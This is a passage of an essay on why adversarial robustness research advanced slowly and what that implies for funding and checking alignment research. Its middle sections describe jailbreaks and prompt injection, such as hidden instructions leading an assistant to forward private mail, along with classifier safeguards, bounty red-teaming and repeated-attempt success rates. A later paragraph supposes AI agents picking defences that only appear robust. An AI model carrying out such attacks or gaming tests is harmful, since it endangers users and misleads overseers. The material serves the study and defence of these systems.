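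They demonstrated this on the handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken under its own rules. When they changed only the background and left the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. They also tried drawing a line across the picture at a random angle, and needed a median of six tries to find an error.

Eykholt and colleagues criticise the usual assumption about how much the attacker knows. One of their examples is a 2023 paper on how a doctor or nurse might hide improper access to patient records from a hospital's monitoring software. They calculated that even an attacker with what the paper treats as partial knowledge would have to know of nearly 25,000 record requests from a single week. A doctor seeing 20 patients a day would know of 140.

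Eykholt and colleagues also object to the requirement that a defence work inside the model, since real systems can watch for suspicious behaviour and block the user. In their test on CIFAR-10, a PGD attack found an adversarial example for an adversarially trained network in all 100 trials, after about 21 queries on average. With a monitor that looked for series of nearly identical pictures, the attacker succeeded before being caught in only 7 trials. But an attacker who sent enough harmless pictures in between could nearly always escape detection, and no monitor can detect an attack prepared on the attacker's own copy of the model. They acknowledge both problems and argue that slowing an attacker down is still worthwhile.

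If the goal was needlessly strict, a more realistic one should allow faster progress. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang et al., 2023) tested this with an attacker who cannot see the defended model and has to prepare attacks on publicly available ones. Its defence kept 62% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest such attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 78%, 2 points below that of an undefended model.

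This is good evidence that assuming a more knowledgeable attacker made the task harder. However, Sitawarin and colleagues designed their defence for this particular attacker, while adversarial training aims to stop one who knows everything about the model, so their higher score comes with a weaker guarantee.

A realistic threat model can also be harder to defend against. Real attackers usually know less than researchers assume, but they can make much larger changes. The digit classifier that scored zero faced an attacker whose only constraint was to keep the digit readable. If the field had replaced its small perturbation budget with this rule, its results would have looked worse.

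There are also good reasons for the usual assumptions. Schwinn and colleagues defend giving the attacker full knowledge because strong attacks measure robustness most accurately and a system shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. They see the research mainly as a way to learn about neural networks and secondarily as a way to protect today's products. Goodfellow co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues but added a similar dissent to it, defending work on small changes as basic research that might later help security.

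The main problem with blaming slow progress on an unrealistic goal is that such a goal can still be reachable. Critics of the goal can explain why success would have mattered little to companies and why some useful defences went unpublished, but not why classifiers still fail on tiny changes that people easily ignore.

### How far can the causes be told apart?

Bad practices could explain the large number of broken defences, but so could the difficulty of the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers try 1,000 ideas, that every working defence gets published, and that reviewers mistakenly accept one in ten of the broken ones. If half the ideas work, conferences publish 500 sound defences and 50 broken ones, so about 9% of the published defences are broken. If only 20 ideas work, they publish 20 sound defences and 98 broken ones, and the share rises to 83%, even though the reviewers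 are just as careful. We therefore can't tell from the failure rate alone whether the reviewing was unusually bad or the problem unusually hard.

The goal also affects the other two causes. Requiring protection against an attacker who knows everything makes the task harder, so honest successes are rarer. If reviewers still insist on success, exaggerated claims are more likely to be published than accurate, modest ones.

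Better testing after 2020 did not speed up progress, but extra data and computing power raised robust accuracy, though the amounts needed for each further gain grew rapidly. This suggests that the difficulty of the problem was the main reason for slow progress in recent years, at least for adversarial training. Bad practices probably mattered more before 2020, when researchers put much of their effort into new kinds of defence that failed when re-tested. The choice of goal probably affected the usefulness of the scores more than the scores themselves.

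The last possibility Bubeck and colleagues list, that nobody has found the right algorithm yet, is still possible. Their proofs of computational difficulty concern artificial tasks, and the scaling law describes a single training method. If a much better method exists, the years spent on defences that didn't work may have delayed its discovery and so contributed to the slow progress since 2020.

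## Did the pattern change with language models?

Much of the field has since turned from image classifiers to language models, and mostly studies two kinds of attack on them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions for the model in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. An assistant with access to a mailbox might follow those instructions and forward private messages to a stranger.

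When the field moved from images to language models, money and staff increased because companies selling the models had a commercial reason to pay for defences. But researchers lost the simple test that had let them catch bad results on images. The problem itself also changed, which makes progress in the two areas hard to compare directly.

### Why companies began to pay

Language model developers have more at stake in robustness than developers of image classifiers did, because few customers would have noticed whether a classifier withstood attacks. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable blocks many requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos has looser limits and is for approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone.

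Failures now also have more serious consequences. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three weeks later, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak had prompted US export controls, and that the model had returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

The first of Anthropic's two papers on its main defence has about 40 authors, and the company offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a successful attack. The University of Maryland's part of the GARD programme had six professors. Author lists are a crude measure of effort, but the difference fits the change in incentives.

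### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that security research on language models is in a worse position than research on images was, because the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

The most basic difficulty is defining a successful attack. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes the label within the budget, but a jailbreak succeeds if the output is harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". If a user types a dangerous sentence and asks the model to repeat it, the output is dangerous text, but the user has learned nothing. There is also no natural budget for jailbreaks. For images, the budget ensures that the correct answer stays the same, but a developer wants the model to withhold bomb instructions whatever the user types, so every possible input is a potential attack.

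Finding the worst input is also harder. PGD works on pictures because brightness varies almost continuously, but words can't be changed in small steps. A 20-word passage drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which to try. Rando and colleagues report that people still found better jailbreaks than programs did. These difficulties also hurt defenders, because adversarial training needs a program that can quickly generate strong attacks, and certified robustness needs a limit on what the attacker may change.

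Researchers usually evaluate a defence by using another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. If the defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, and both miss the same tenth of the harmful answers, the filter lets those answers through, the judge labels them harmless, and the defence gets a perfect score. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

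Schwinn and colleagues also point out that researchers can no longer spot a faulty test by checking whether a defence survives an unlimited attack. Automated attacks on language models often fail even when they are unlimited and the model has no special defence. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence about both the model and the test.

Published defences for language models nevertheless failed much as those for images had. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, defeated twelve defences, most with attack success rates above 90%. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the twelve.

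### Objections to the pessimistic view

Rando and colleagues discuss four alternative views, one of which is that the new problems only look harder because the field has stopped working on toy problems. The field could have defined a toy version for language models, such as jailbreaks confined to a short opening phrase, but it mostly chose to study attackers with no such limits. This is a reasonable defence of that choice and a response to the complaint that Gilmer and colleagues made about image research, but it doesn't make progress any easier to measure. Rando and colleagues accept that attacks on real products are worth publishing when the danger is clear, but they think scientific understanding needs small, exactly defined problems.

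Another view is that preventing jailbreaks is easier than classifying pictures robustly. A classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, whereas a language model should never give instructions for building explosives, so a defence might only have to recognise and suppress that content. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, which makes it hard to define what the model must never output or to test that it never does. They add that defences which look for warning signs inside the model resemble the detectors for adversarial images that failed in 2017.

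The other two views concern what companies are doing now. The first is that several imperfect layers of protection may reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but worry that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems. The second is that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say worst-case security has "barely improved". The evidence from companies and outside testers since 2025 bears mainly on these two views.

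### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's defence is the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two language models to guard the main one. An input classifier reads the user's message, and an output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

The "constitution" lists, in ordinary language, what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allows explaining school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes example questions and answers for each category, and other programs translate them, reword them and disguise them as known kinds of jailbreak. The classifiers learn from these examples. If a new danger emerges, the company can edit the list and train new classifiers.

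The researchers set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that work on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a domain and produce detailed answers. They reasoned that a novice trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell which answers were wrong, so one leaked answer would be much less useful than a dependable method.

They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, using ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours on it, with a best estimate of 4,720. Nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, or more than six answered in similar detail. One apparent success depended on a software error that kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it.

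The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable, so Sharma and colleagues built a second version, which increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. In an automated test, this version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The second version is practical to run, but the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, and an automated test is a weak substitute for people trying to break a defence.

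A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported that further testing had found universal jailbreaks against the older design. Its output classifier received only the answer, and some harmful answers look innocent without the question. The new design replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together. This worked better but took 50% more compute to run.

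To reduce the cost, they added a cheap first check called a linear probe. While the main model writes, it computes a long list of internal numbers, a. The probe turns these into an estimated probability of harm,

p = σ(w · a + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b. The main model has already computed a, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. In one comparison it needed about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Only exchanges that the probe finds suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, go to the larger classifier, and the final score combines both.

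The researchers tested each version by offering people rewards for attacks. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
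| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. The final version uses about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone. If the older design still added about a quarter to the compute needed to run the main model, the new one would add less than 1%. Refusals improved less than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 suggests, because their own copy of the older design refused only 0.073%.

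The evidence that the final version is the most robust is also fairly weak. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. At the older design's rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 such vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the three newer versions combined, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. So the newer designs seem better than the older one, but the ranking among them is uncertain. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds.

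A failed search can also mislead because other testers might have succeeded. No tester in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but expert testers outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. The same experts might also have found some for the final version if they had attacked it.

Even this limited evidence took a lot of work to gather. The 1,736 hours equal 217 eight-hour working days, whereas Carlini needed about two days to check a new image defence. Many of the testers were presumably less skilled than Carlini, so the ratio overstates the difference in difficulty, but companies are clearly paying for a lot of labour to replace a test that used to take little.

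### How long outside experts need

Tests by outsiders are better evidence of progress than developers' own tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. Breaking the second took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort.

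This is a large change in a short time, but it is based on a comparison of only two systems. The institute doesn't name them, and they may come from different companies, so the difference may partly reflect how much one company cares about safeguards rather than progress across the industry. The institute also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

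Progress was concentrated in the areas companies had worked on. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking a model took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can cheaply train away refusals or switch off a separate classifier.

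The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources its developer puts into them. This conclusion is a judgement by experienced testers, who had no figures for what each company spent.

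*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported similar results from a larger comparison. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in a domain. Finding one cost $58 for Grok 4.5 across all domains and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It credited the two stronger results to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence.

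The leaderboard has the same limitation as AutoAttack on images. It combines known techniques rather than designing a new attack for each defence, so a good score shows only that the model resisted those techniques. FAR.AI called its result "not a certificate of safety". For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated attacks may therefore be catching up with human ones, which would make strong tests cheaper but also help attackers.

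FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, has spent a decade on adversarial robustness. He was fairly pessimistic about effective defences until recently, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview about the leaderboard. Days later, he and a colleague still described safeguards as "not robust" in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The two positions are compatible, because an attack can become much harder and still be possible.

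### One attempt or two hundred

Prompt injection shows the difference between average-case and worst-case progress most clearly. Developers now publish some results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt, at least one attack had succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

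Later models resisted single attacks far better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate of 0.43% for the same kind of computer use. That is about a fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6, so a user who occasionally meets a malicious web page is much safer.

A persistent attacker is another matter. If every attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

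1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.43% and n = 200, the formula gives 58%. The true figure is probably lower, because attempts aren't independent. The formula also predicts practically 100% for Opus 4.6, but some targets evidently resisted every attempt. Still, a very low average can't by itself show that a model is safe from someone who keeps trying.

The system cards from later in 2026 mostly report further gains. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak. This is encouraging, but it again shows only that a search found nothing, and the previous version's safeguards had needed repair within weeks of release.

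These gains also have a drawback for users. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average and passed the question to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had tuned them conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The 5% figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate in the classifier paper, which counts queries rather than sessions, and Fable's safeguards also cover cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms, though its classifiers were still deliberately set to block some harmless requests to leave a margin for error.

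### Did money make up for weaker checks?

There is fairly good evidence that money helped. Some systems became much harder to break within months, according to outside testers who had no obvious reason to flatter the developers. The well-defended models came from developers who had invested in defence, and those same models were weak in areas where the developers had spent less. Companies also partly made up for the lack of a cheap test by paying hundreds of people to attack their systems and then fixing what those people found.

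But the goal was easier than it had been for images. A robust image classifier has to label every altered picture correctly, even when the attacker has a copy of the model. A company guarding a language model keeps the model on its own computers, and it can refuse to answer, ban a suspicious user or repair a weakness after release. It can also tolerate some leaks, because an attack that extracts a few answers doesn't count as a universal jailbreak. Image defences also did better when Sitawarin and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not see the model.

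Secrecy probably accounts for some of the hours as well. Sharma and colleagues left out details of their classifiers for security reasons, so an outside attacker has to spend time working out what the defence does, which would be unnecessary if the design leaked. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Testers' hours and estimated dollar costs are useful measures, but both depend on who is attacking and what they already know.

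Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since the weaker models in FAR.AI's comparison were also closed and were broken for a few hundred dollars or less. Spending on defenses seems to have made attacks more expensive for a few systems and a few kinds of misuse. It has not yet produced worst-case security, which was the goal of the work on images and has not been achieved there either. The higher cost may be enough for now for a company trying to stop novices from building weapons, but it is less reassuring if the attacker is a government or an AI system that can make thousands of attempts cheaply.

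## What does the record imply for the resource explanation?

Spending money made some language models harder to break, which fits the resource explanation. But the strong form of that explanation is about alignment research as a whole, and the slow progress of robustness research seems to count against it. Whether this is good evidence depends on how many resources a field must have before a shortage can no longer explain its failures.

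### How scarce are people and money?

In 2023, Aschenbrenner roughly estimated that there were 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 capabilities researchers. He based the larger figure partly on the attendance of 30,000 at a single machine learning conference. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time, and about seven of them were on its team for aligning systems more capable than people. Aschenbrenner argued that the lack of progress was almost no evidence that alignment was intractable, because an effort of that size and quality could not have built GPT-4 either. He wanted an alignment effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US government's crash programme for covid vaccines.

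A more recent count is still low. In March 2026, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat points out that the count has no definition of safety work, so the companies may be counting different things.

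The number of alignment researchers depends heavily on which work is counted. In *PSA*, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett counted only people trying directly to align superintelligent AI. They listed the Alignment Research Center, probably the new nonprofit Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some academics and independent researchers. They left out most work on testing models for dangerous abilities, controlling models that may be misaligned, and making current models behave well. The reply that estimated "a few hundred people" included research on honesty, supervising capable models, and understanding their internal workings, because its author expected those techniques to remain useful as models improve. Another reply raised a shortage of access to models, since researchers outside the leading companies often can't use the largest ones, let alone train them.

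Funding has grown much faster than these headcounts suggest. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that the foundation had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Sequent, now called Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that the "enormous difference in capital" between nonprofits and the leading AI companies has long held safety research back. Part of the grant, $52 million, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

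Public funding is smaller. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund with several partners. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund's total at £27 million, or at most £450,000 on average for each of its first 60 projects. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

Much more money may follow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That figure covers all causes, and only part of it would go to AI safety. Anthropic had gone public by late November, but Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, worries that safety funding now depends heavily on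 the value of AI companies and could shrink if they crash.

Money may no longer be the scarcest resource. Coefficient Giving reports having more promising projects than people to work on them, and says the main limit on its work is its own staff's time. A funder can double its grants in a year, but training twice as many good researchers takes longer.

### The argument from robustness

The case against the strong resource explanation has three premises:

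1. If a lack of resources were the only reason alignment lags, a well-funded field working on a similar problem would advance quickly.
2. Robustness research was well funded.
3. Robustness research did not advance quickly.

It follows that a lack of resources is not the only reason. The argument is valid if "well funded" means the same thing throughout, but it is hard to find one meaning that makes both of the first two premises true. According to the strong explanation, alignment would keep pace if it had the staff and budgets of capabilities research. The first premise follows from this only if "well funded" means funded like capabilities research, but robustness research never was, so the second premise is false. If "well funded" means well funded for an academic subject, the second premise is true, but a defender of the strong explanation can reject the first.

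The argument is stronger against the more modest claim that a few hundred more researchers would end alignment's lag, since robustness research had about that many and still progressed slowly.

If we treat every failure in robustness research as a sign that the field needed more resources, no historical record could count against the strong resource explanation. It is more useful to ask what resources the field had, how much was wasted, and what happened when researchers got more.

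### Was robustness research rich or poor?

The available figures cover different years and don't measure quite the same things, but the differences are large:

| | Robustness research | Alignment and related safety work | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 285 to 1,140 full-time on average, 2013 to 2025 | About 300 in 2023 | About 100,000 in 2023 |
| Money | GARD, probably under $100 million in total | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 from Coefficient Giving alone | Billions of dollars a year at each leading developer |

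Robustness had at least as many people as alignment did in 2023, but it is less clear that it had more money. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 alone were larger than the probable cost of the whole GARD programme. GARD was only one source of money for robustness, and Coefficient Giving's figure covers much besides alignment, including a large grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Still, if GARD is enough to call robustness research well funded, then AI safety is very well funded today.

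The resource gap between robustness and capabilities research is clearest in computing power. At the chip speed Bartoldson and colleagues assumed, 25,000 leading chips could train their best CIFAR-10 model in minutes. Developers of frontier language models run clusters of that size for months, and they can fund further experiments with revenue from customers.

### How much labour went to waste?

The field's headcount overstates its useful resources because some of its labour went into broken defences. If, for illustration, three-quarters of the work was lost this way, the equivalent of 285 to 1,140 full-time researchers did the useful work of about 70 to 285. A defender of the resource explanation could argue that, counting only useful work, robustness research was as short of people as alignment.

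This is a reasonable point, but alignment headcounts need the same discount. Some alignment research will also turn out to be mistaken or irrelevant, and Nguyen and Barnett in effect claim in their post that most safety work doesn't address the central problem. If only a quarter of the 300 people in Aschenbrenner's count were doing useful work, alignment had 75 such people, and robustness again had at least as many.

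Waste also has a different remedy from scarcity. If three-quarters of the work is wasted, doubling the staff doubles the useful work. Cutting the waste to half does the same without hiring anybody, provided that researchers who drop a bad idea sooner go on to find a better one. Many of the broken defences had faults that known attacks could expose in a few weeks, so better testing would have been the cheaper remedy. (If most of the failures came from the difficulty of the problem, better testing would have saved less.)

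### Was progress slow for the price?

A defender of the resource explanation could also argue that robustness research moved slowly because the field was small. Closing about 65% of the gap to a plausible ceiling on CIFAR-10 in six years may be respectable progress for a few hundred people with modest computing power.

Two parts of the record weaken this defence. First, progress on CIFAR-10 slowed after 2020, even though the leading teams were using far more data and computing power. Second, the gains on the leaderboard, which measures robustness against one kind of small change, did not carry over to the wider problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a benchmark called MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case across these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

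### What did extra resources buy?

Researchers who used more images, larger networks and more computation got better results with much the same method. This is good evidence for the weak form of the resource explanation, at least in this field.

But the returns were small. In the longer training run by Wu and colleagues, robust accuracy rose at a rate of about 4 points for each tenfold increase in training. The scaling law predicts a smaller gain, averaging 1.8 points for each of the nine tenfold increases between the best leaderboard model and 90% robust accuracy.

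These rates suggest roughly what robustness research might have achieved with a budget closer to that of capabilities research. At these rates, a thousand times the computation (three tenfold increases) would raise the leaderboard record from about 74% to somewhere between 79% and 86%. The true figure could lie outside that range, because the two rates come from different kinds of network and returns shrink as accuracy approaches the ceiling. Such a gain would be valuable, but the record would still fall short of the 90.5% estimated for people, and it would cover only one dataset of very small images.

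Robustness research makes the strong resource explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out. A large increase in computing power would probably have led to real progress without solving the problem, unless someone also found a better method. More funding might have led to one by paying for more people to try unusual ideas. We can't use the existing method's performance to estimate how much a better one would have helped.

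Robustness researchers could at least turn computing power into progress, because adversarial training improves with scale. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment also needs ways to turn more computing power into models that are more honest and follow people's intentions better. Without such methods, a larger budget would mostly fund the search for them. Resolution similarly says that its own sector now has to work out how to turn additional capital into progress on safety.

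### What would AI research labour add?

AI agents may soon make research labour far less scarce. Resolution plans to use them for mathematical work on alignment because it believes the best systems can now make real theoretical progress. If alignment lags only because there are too few researchers, a large supply of capable agents should end the lag.

Robustness research would be a natural place to try using AI agents, since it has public code, standard tests and a leaderboard. But nobody appears to have published an agent-designed image-classifier defence that resists adversarial examples better than the best human designs. This doesn't show that agents can't produce one, because much of the field has moved on to language models and perhaps nobody with strong agents and enough computing power has tried.

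*MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do machine learning research, includes a task to improve adversarial training on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The agent may change how the training procedure generates attacks and calculates the loss, and the benchmark compares the result with several established methods. The agent may not change the images, the network design or the attacks used in the final test. These rules allow a fair comparison of training methods, but they exclude the extra data and larger networks behind most of the progress since 2018. Even a very good agent would therefore be working on the part of the problem where human researchers made the least progress.

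Other recent projects address related problems. In *FML-bench* (2026), agents try to improve a defence for a digit classifier, but against attackers who tamper with the training data. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write attacks and defences for a driving system and a walking robot. For each system, the two sides responded to each other's programs over eight generations. The defending agents got the machines working again after particular attacks. For example, the robot's defender changed how its software checked data about the robot's state. But Benaharon and colleagues concluded that these repairs did not show lasting robustness, because a defence that works against the current attack may fail against the next.

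Agents have done better on ordinary training. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that agents improved a method for training CIFAR-10 classifiers, mainly by combining known ideas. It also gives two conditions for such work: each trial must fit within the available resources, and something outside the agent must check the result. Attack research meets both conditions fairly well, which helps explain why the agents in *Claudini* succeeded.

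Defence research meets them less well. A trial often requires a full round of adversarial training, and extra labour does little to shorten it. If researchers' own work takes up a share s of a project's time, and agents do that work k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If training runs take half of a project's time and agents do the rest 100 times as fast, the project takes about half as long as before. Agents could save more time by choosing better experiments or by running many at once, though the latter takes more chips. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* makes a similar argument about alignment, predicting that the work will need repeated rounds of experiments, in which AI can help but will not be a "magic bullet".

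The other difficulty is checking the results, because agents that try thousands of defences against a fixed attack are more likely to select one that only masks the gradient. If 100 of 10,000 candidates mask the gradient and seem to gain 20 points, while ten really gain 2 points, an agent that keeps the highest scores will choose from the 100 that don't work. A second group of agents would therefore have to design attacks specifically for each promising defence.

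A large AI company could afford such an experiment. At the speed Bartoldson and colleagues assumed, 25,000 chips could complete a thousand training runs as large as the one for their best model in a few days. Agents would then have far more trials at that scale than academic teams could pay for.

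## What does the record imply for the verifiability explanation?

A thousand extra training runs are useful only if researchers can tell which of the resulting models are robust. According to the verifiability explanation, alignment lags because its researchers rarely have a comparable test for alignment. Carlini could judge a new image defence in two days, yet robustness research was still slow. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because robustness research was easy to check in only some senses.

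### The case for the explanation

Bowkis and colleagues divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on whether someone has completed a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, but this can be harmless. Nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like, for example, but people easily recognise one in a picture. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They think alignment research has many of these, including the final judgement about whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe.

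Scientists in other fields also misjudge evidence. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that repeated testing corrects such mistakes well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Alignment researchers can't rely on repeated testing to correct their most important mistake, an over-optimistic safety assessment, because it might come to light only after a company has released a dangerous model.

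Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of wrongly finding a dangerous model safe. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about 0.1% of the time. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong whenever it is false, then all ten will be wrong at least 10% of the time. A reviewer who misses the shared assumption will underestimate the risk by a factor of at least 100.

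Griffin's note, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. A drug company can test a compound in a petri dish, which is safe but may mislead, or in patients, which is more direct but may kill someone. Capabilities researchers have many options in between. They may struggle to judge a research idea by itself, but the idea eventually affects benchmark scores or profits, and they can usually tolerate a failure. Alignment may have no test that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

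Some alignment research is easier to check than the rest. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they check whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they rely almost entirely on argument. Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science, with some unusual advantages. Experimenters can inspect a model's internals and run tests at computer speed, and they often need less computing power than capabilities researchers. On this view, the verifiability explanation applies mainly to conceptual work, such as identifying threats and judging a whole safety case.

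One reply to the essay pointed out that capabilities research still has an advantage overall, because developers eventually learn from revenue whether their work succeeded, and they can recover from failures. Another argued that normal science also needs conceptual judgement, because experimenters may not be measuring what they think they are. Two experiments on how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical might give 1 and 10 milliseconds, and repeating them would not resolve the difference if one had timed a different process. Many robustness papers had this problem. Anyone could reproduce the reported accuracy, but it was high only because the defences were tested against weak attacks.

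### Four meanings of "checkable"

Robustness is a number-go-up field by Carlsmith's definition, which should make it one of the easiest to check. But a field can be checkable in at least four senses:

- people can expose an error when a claim is false;
- people can confirm success when a claim is true;
- each attempt yields a graded signal, so researchers can tell a slightly better idea from a slightly worse one;
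- researchers agree on what counts as success.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes a similar list for the tasks on which developers train AI. Wei's "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI on it. The list includes agreement about good solutions, low noise and the ability to rank solutions, but it doesn't separate exposing errors from confirming success, a distinction that matters a great deal for robustness.

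Robustness research does best on exposing errors, since a single successful attack is enough.

Confirming success is much harder. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified robustness, discusses programs that either prove a network robust on a picture or produce a counterexample. For common networks this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. A counterexample is a single picture that other people can check easily, but a proof that none exists may be enormous. If the problem classes NP and coNP are different, as most computer scientists believe, some robust networks have no short proof of their robustness.

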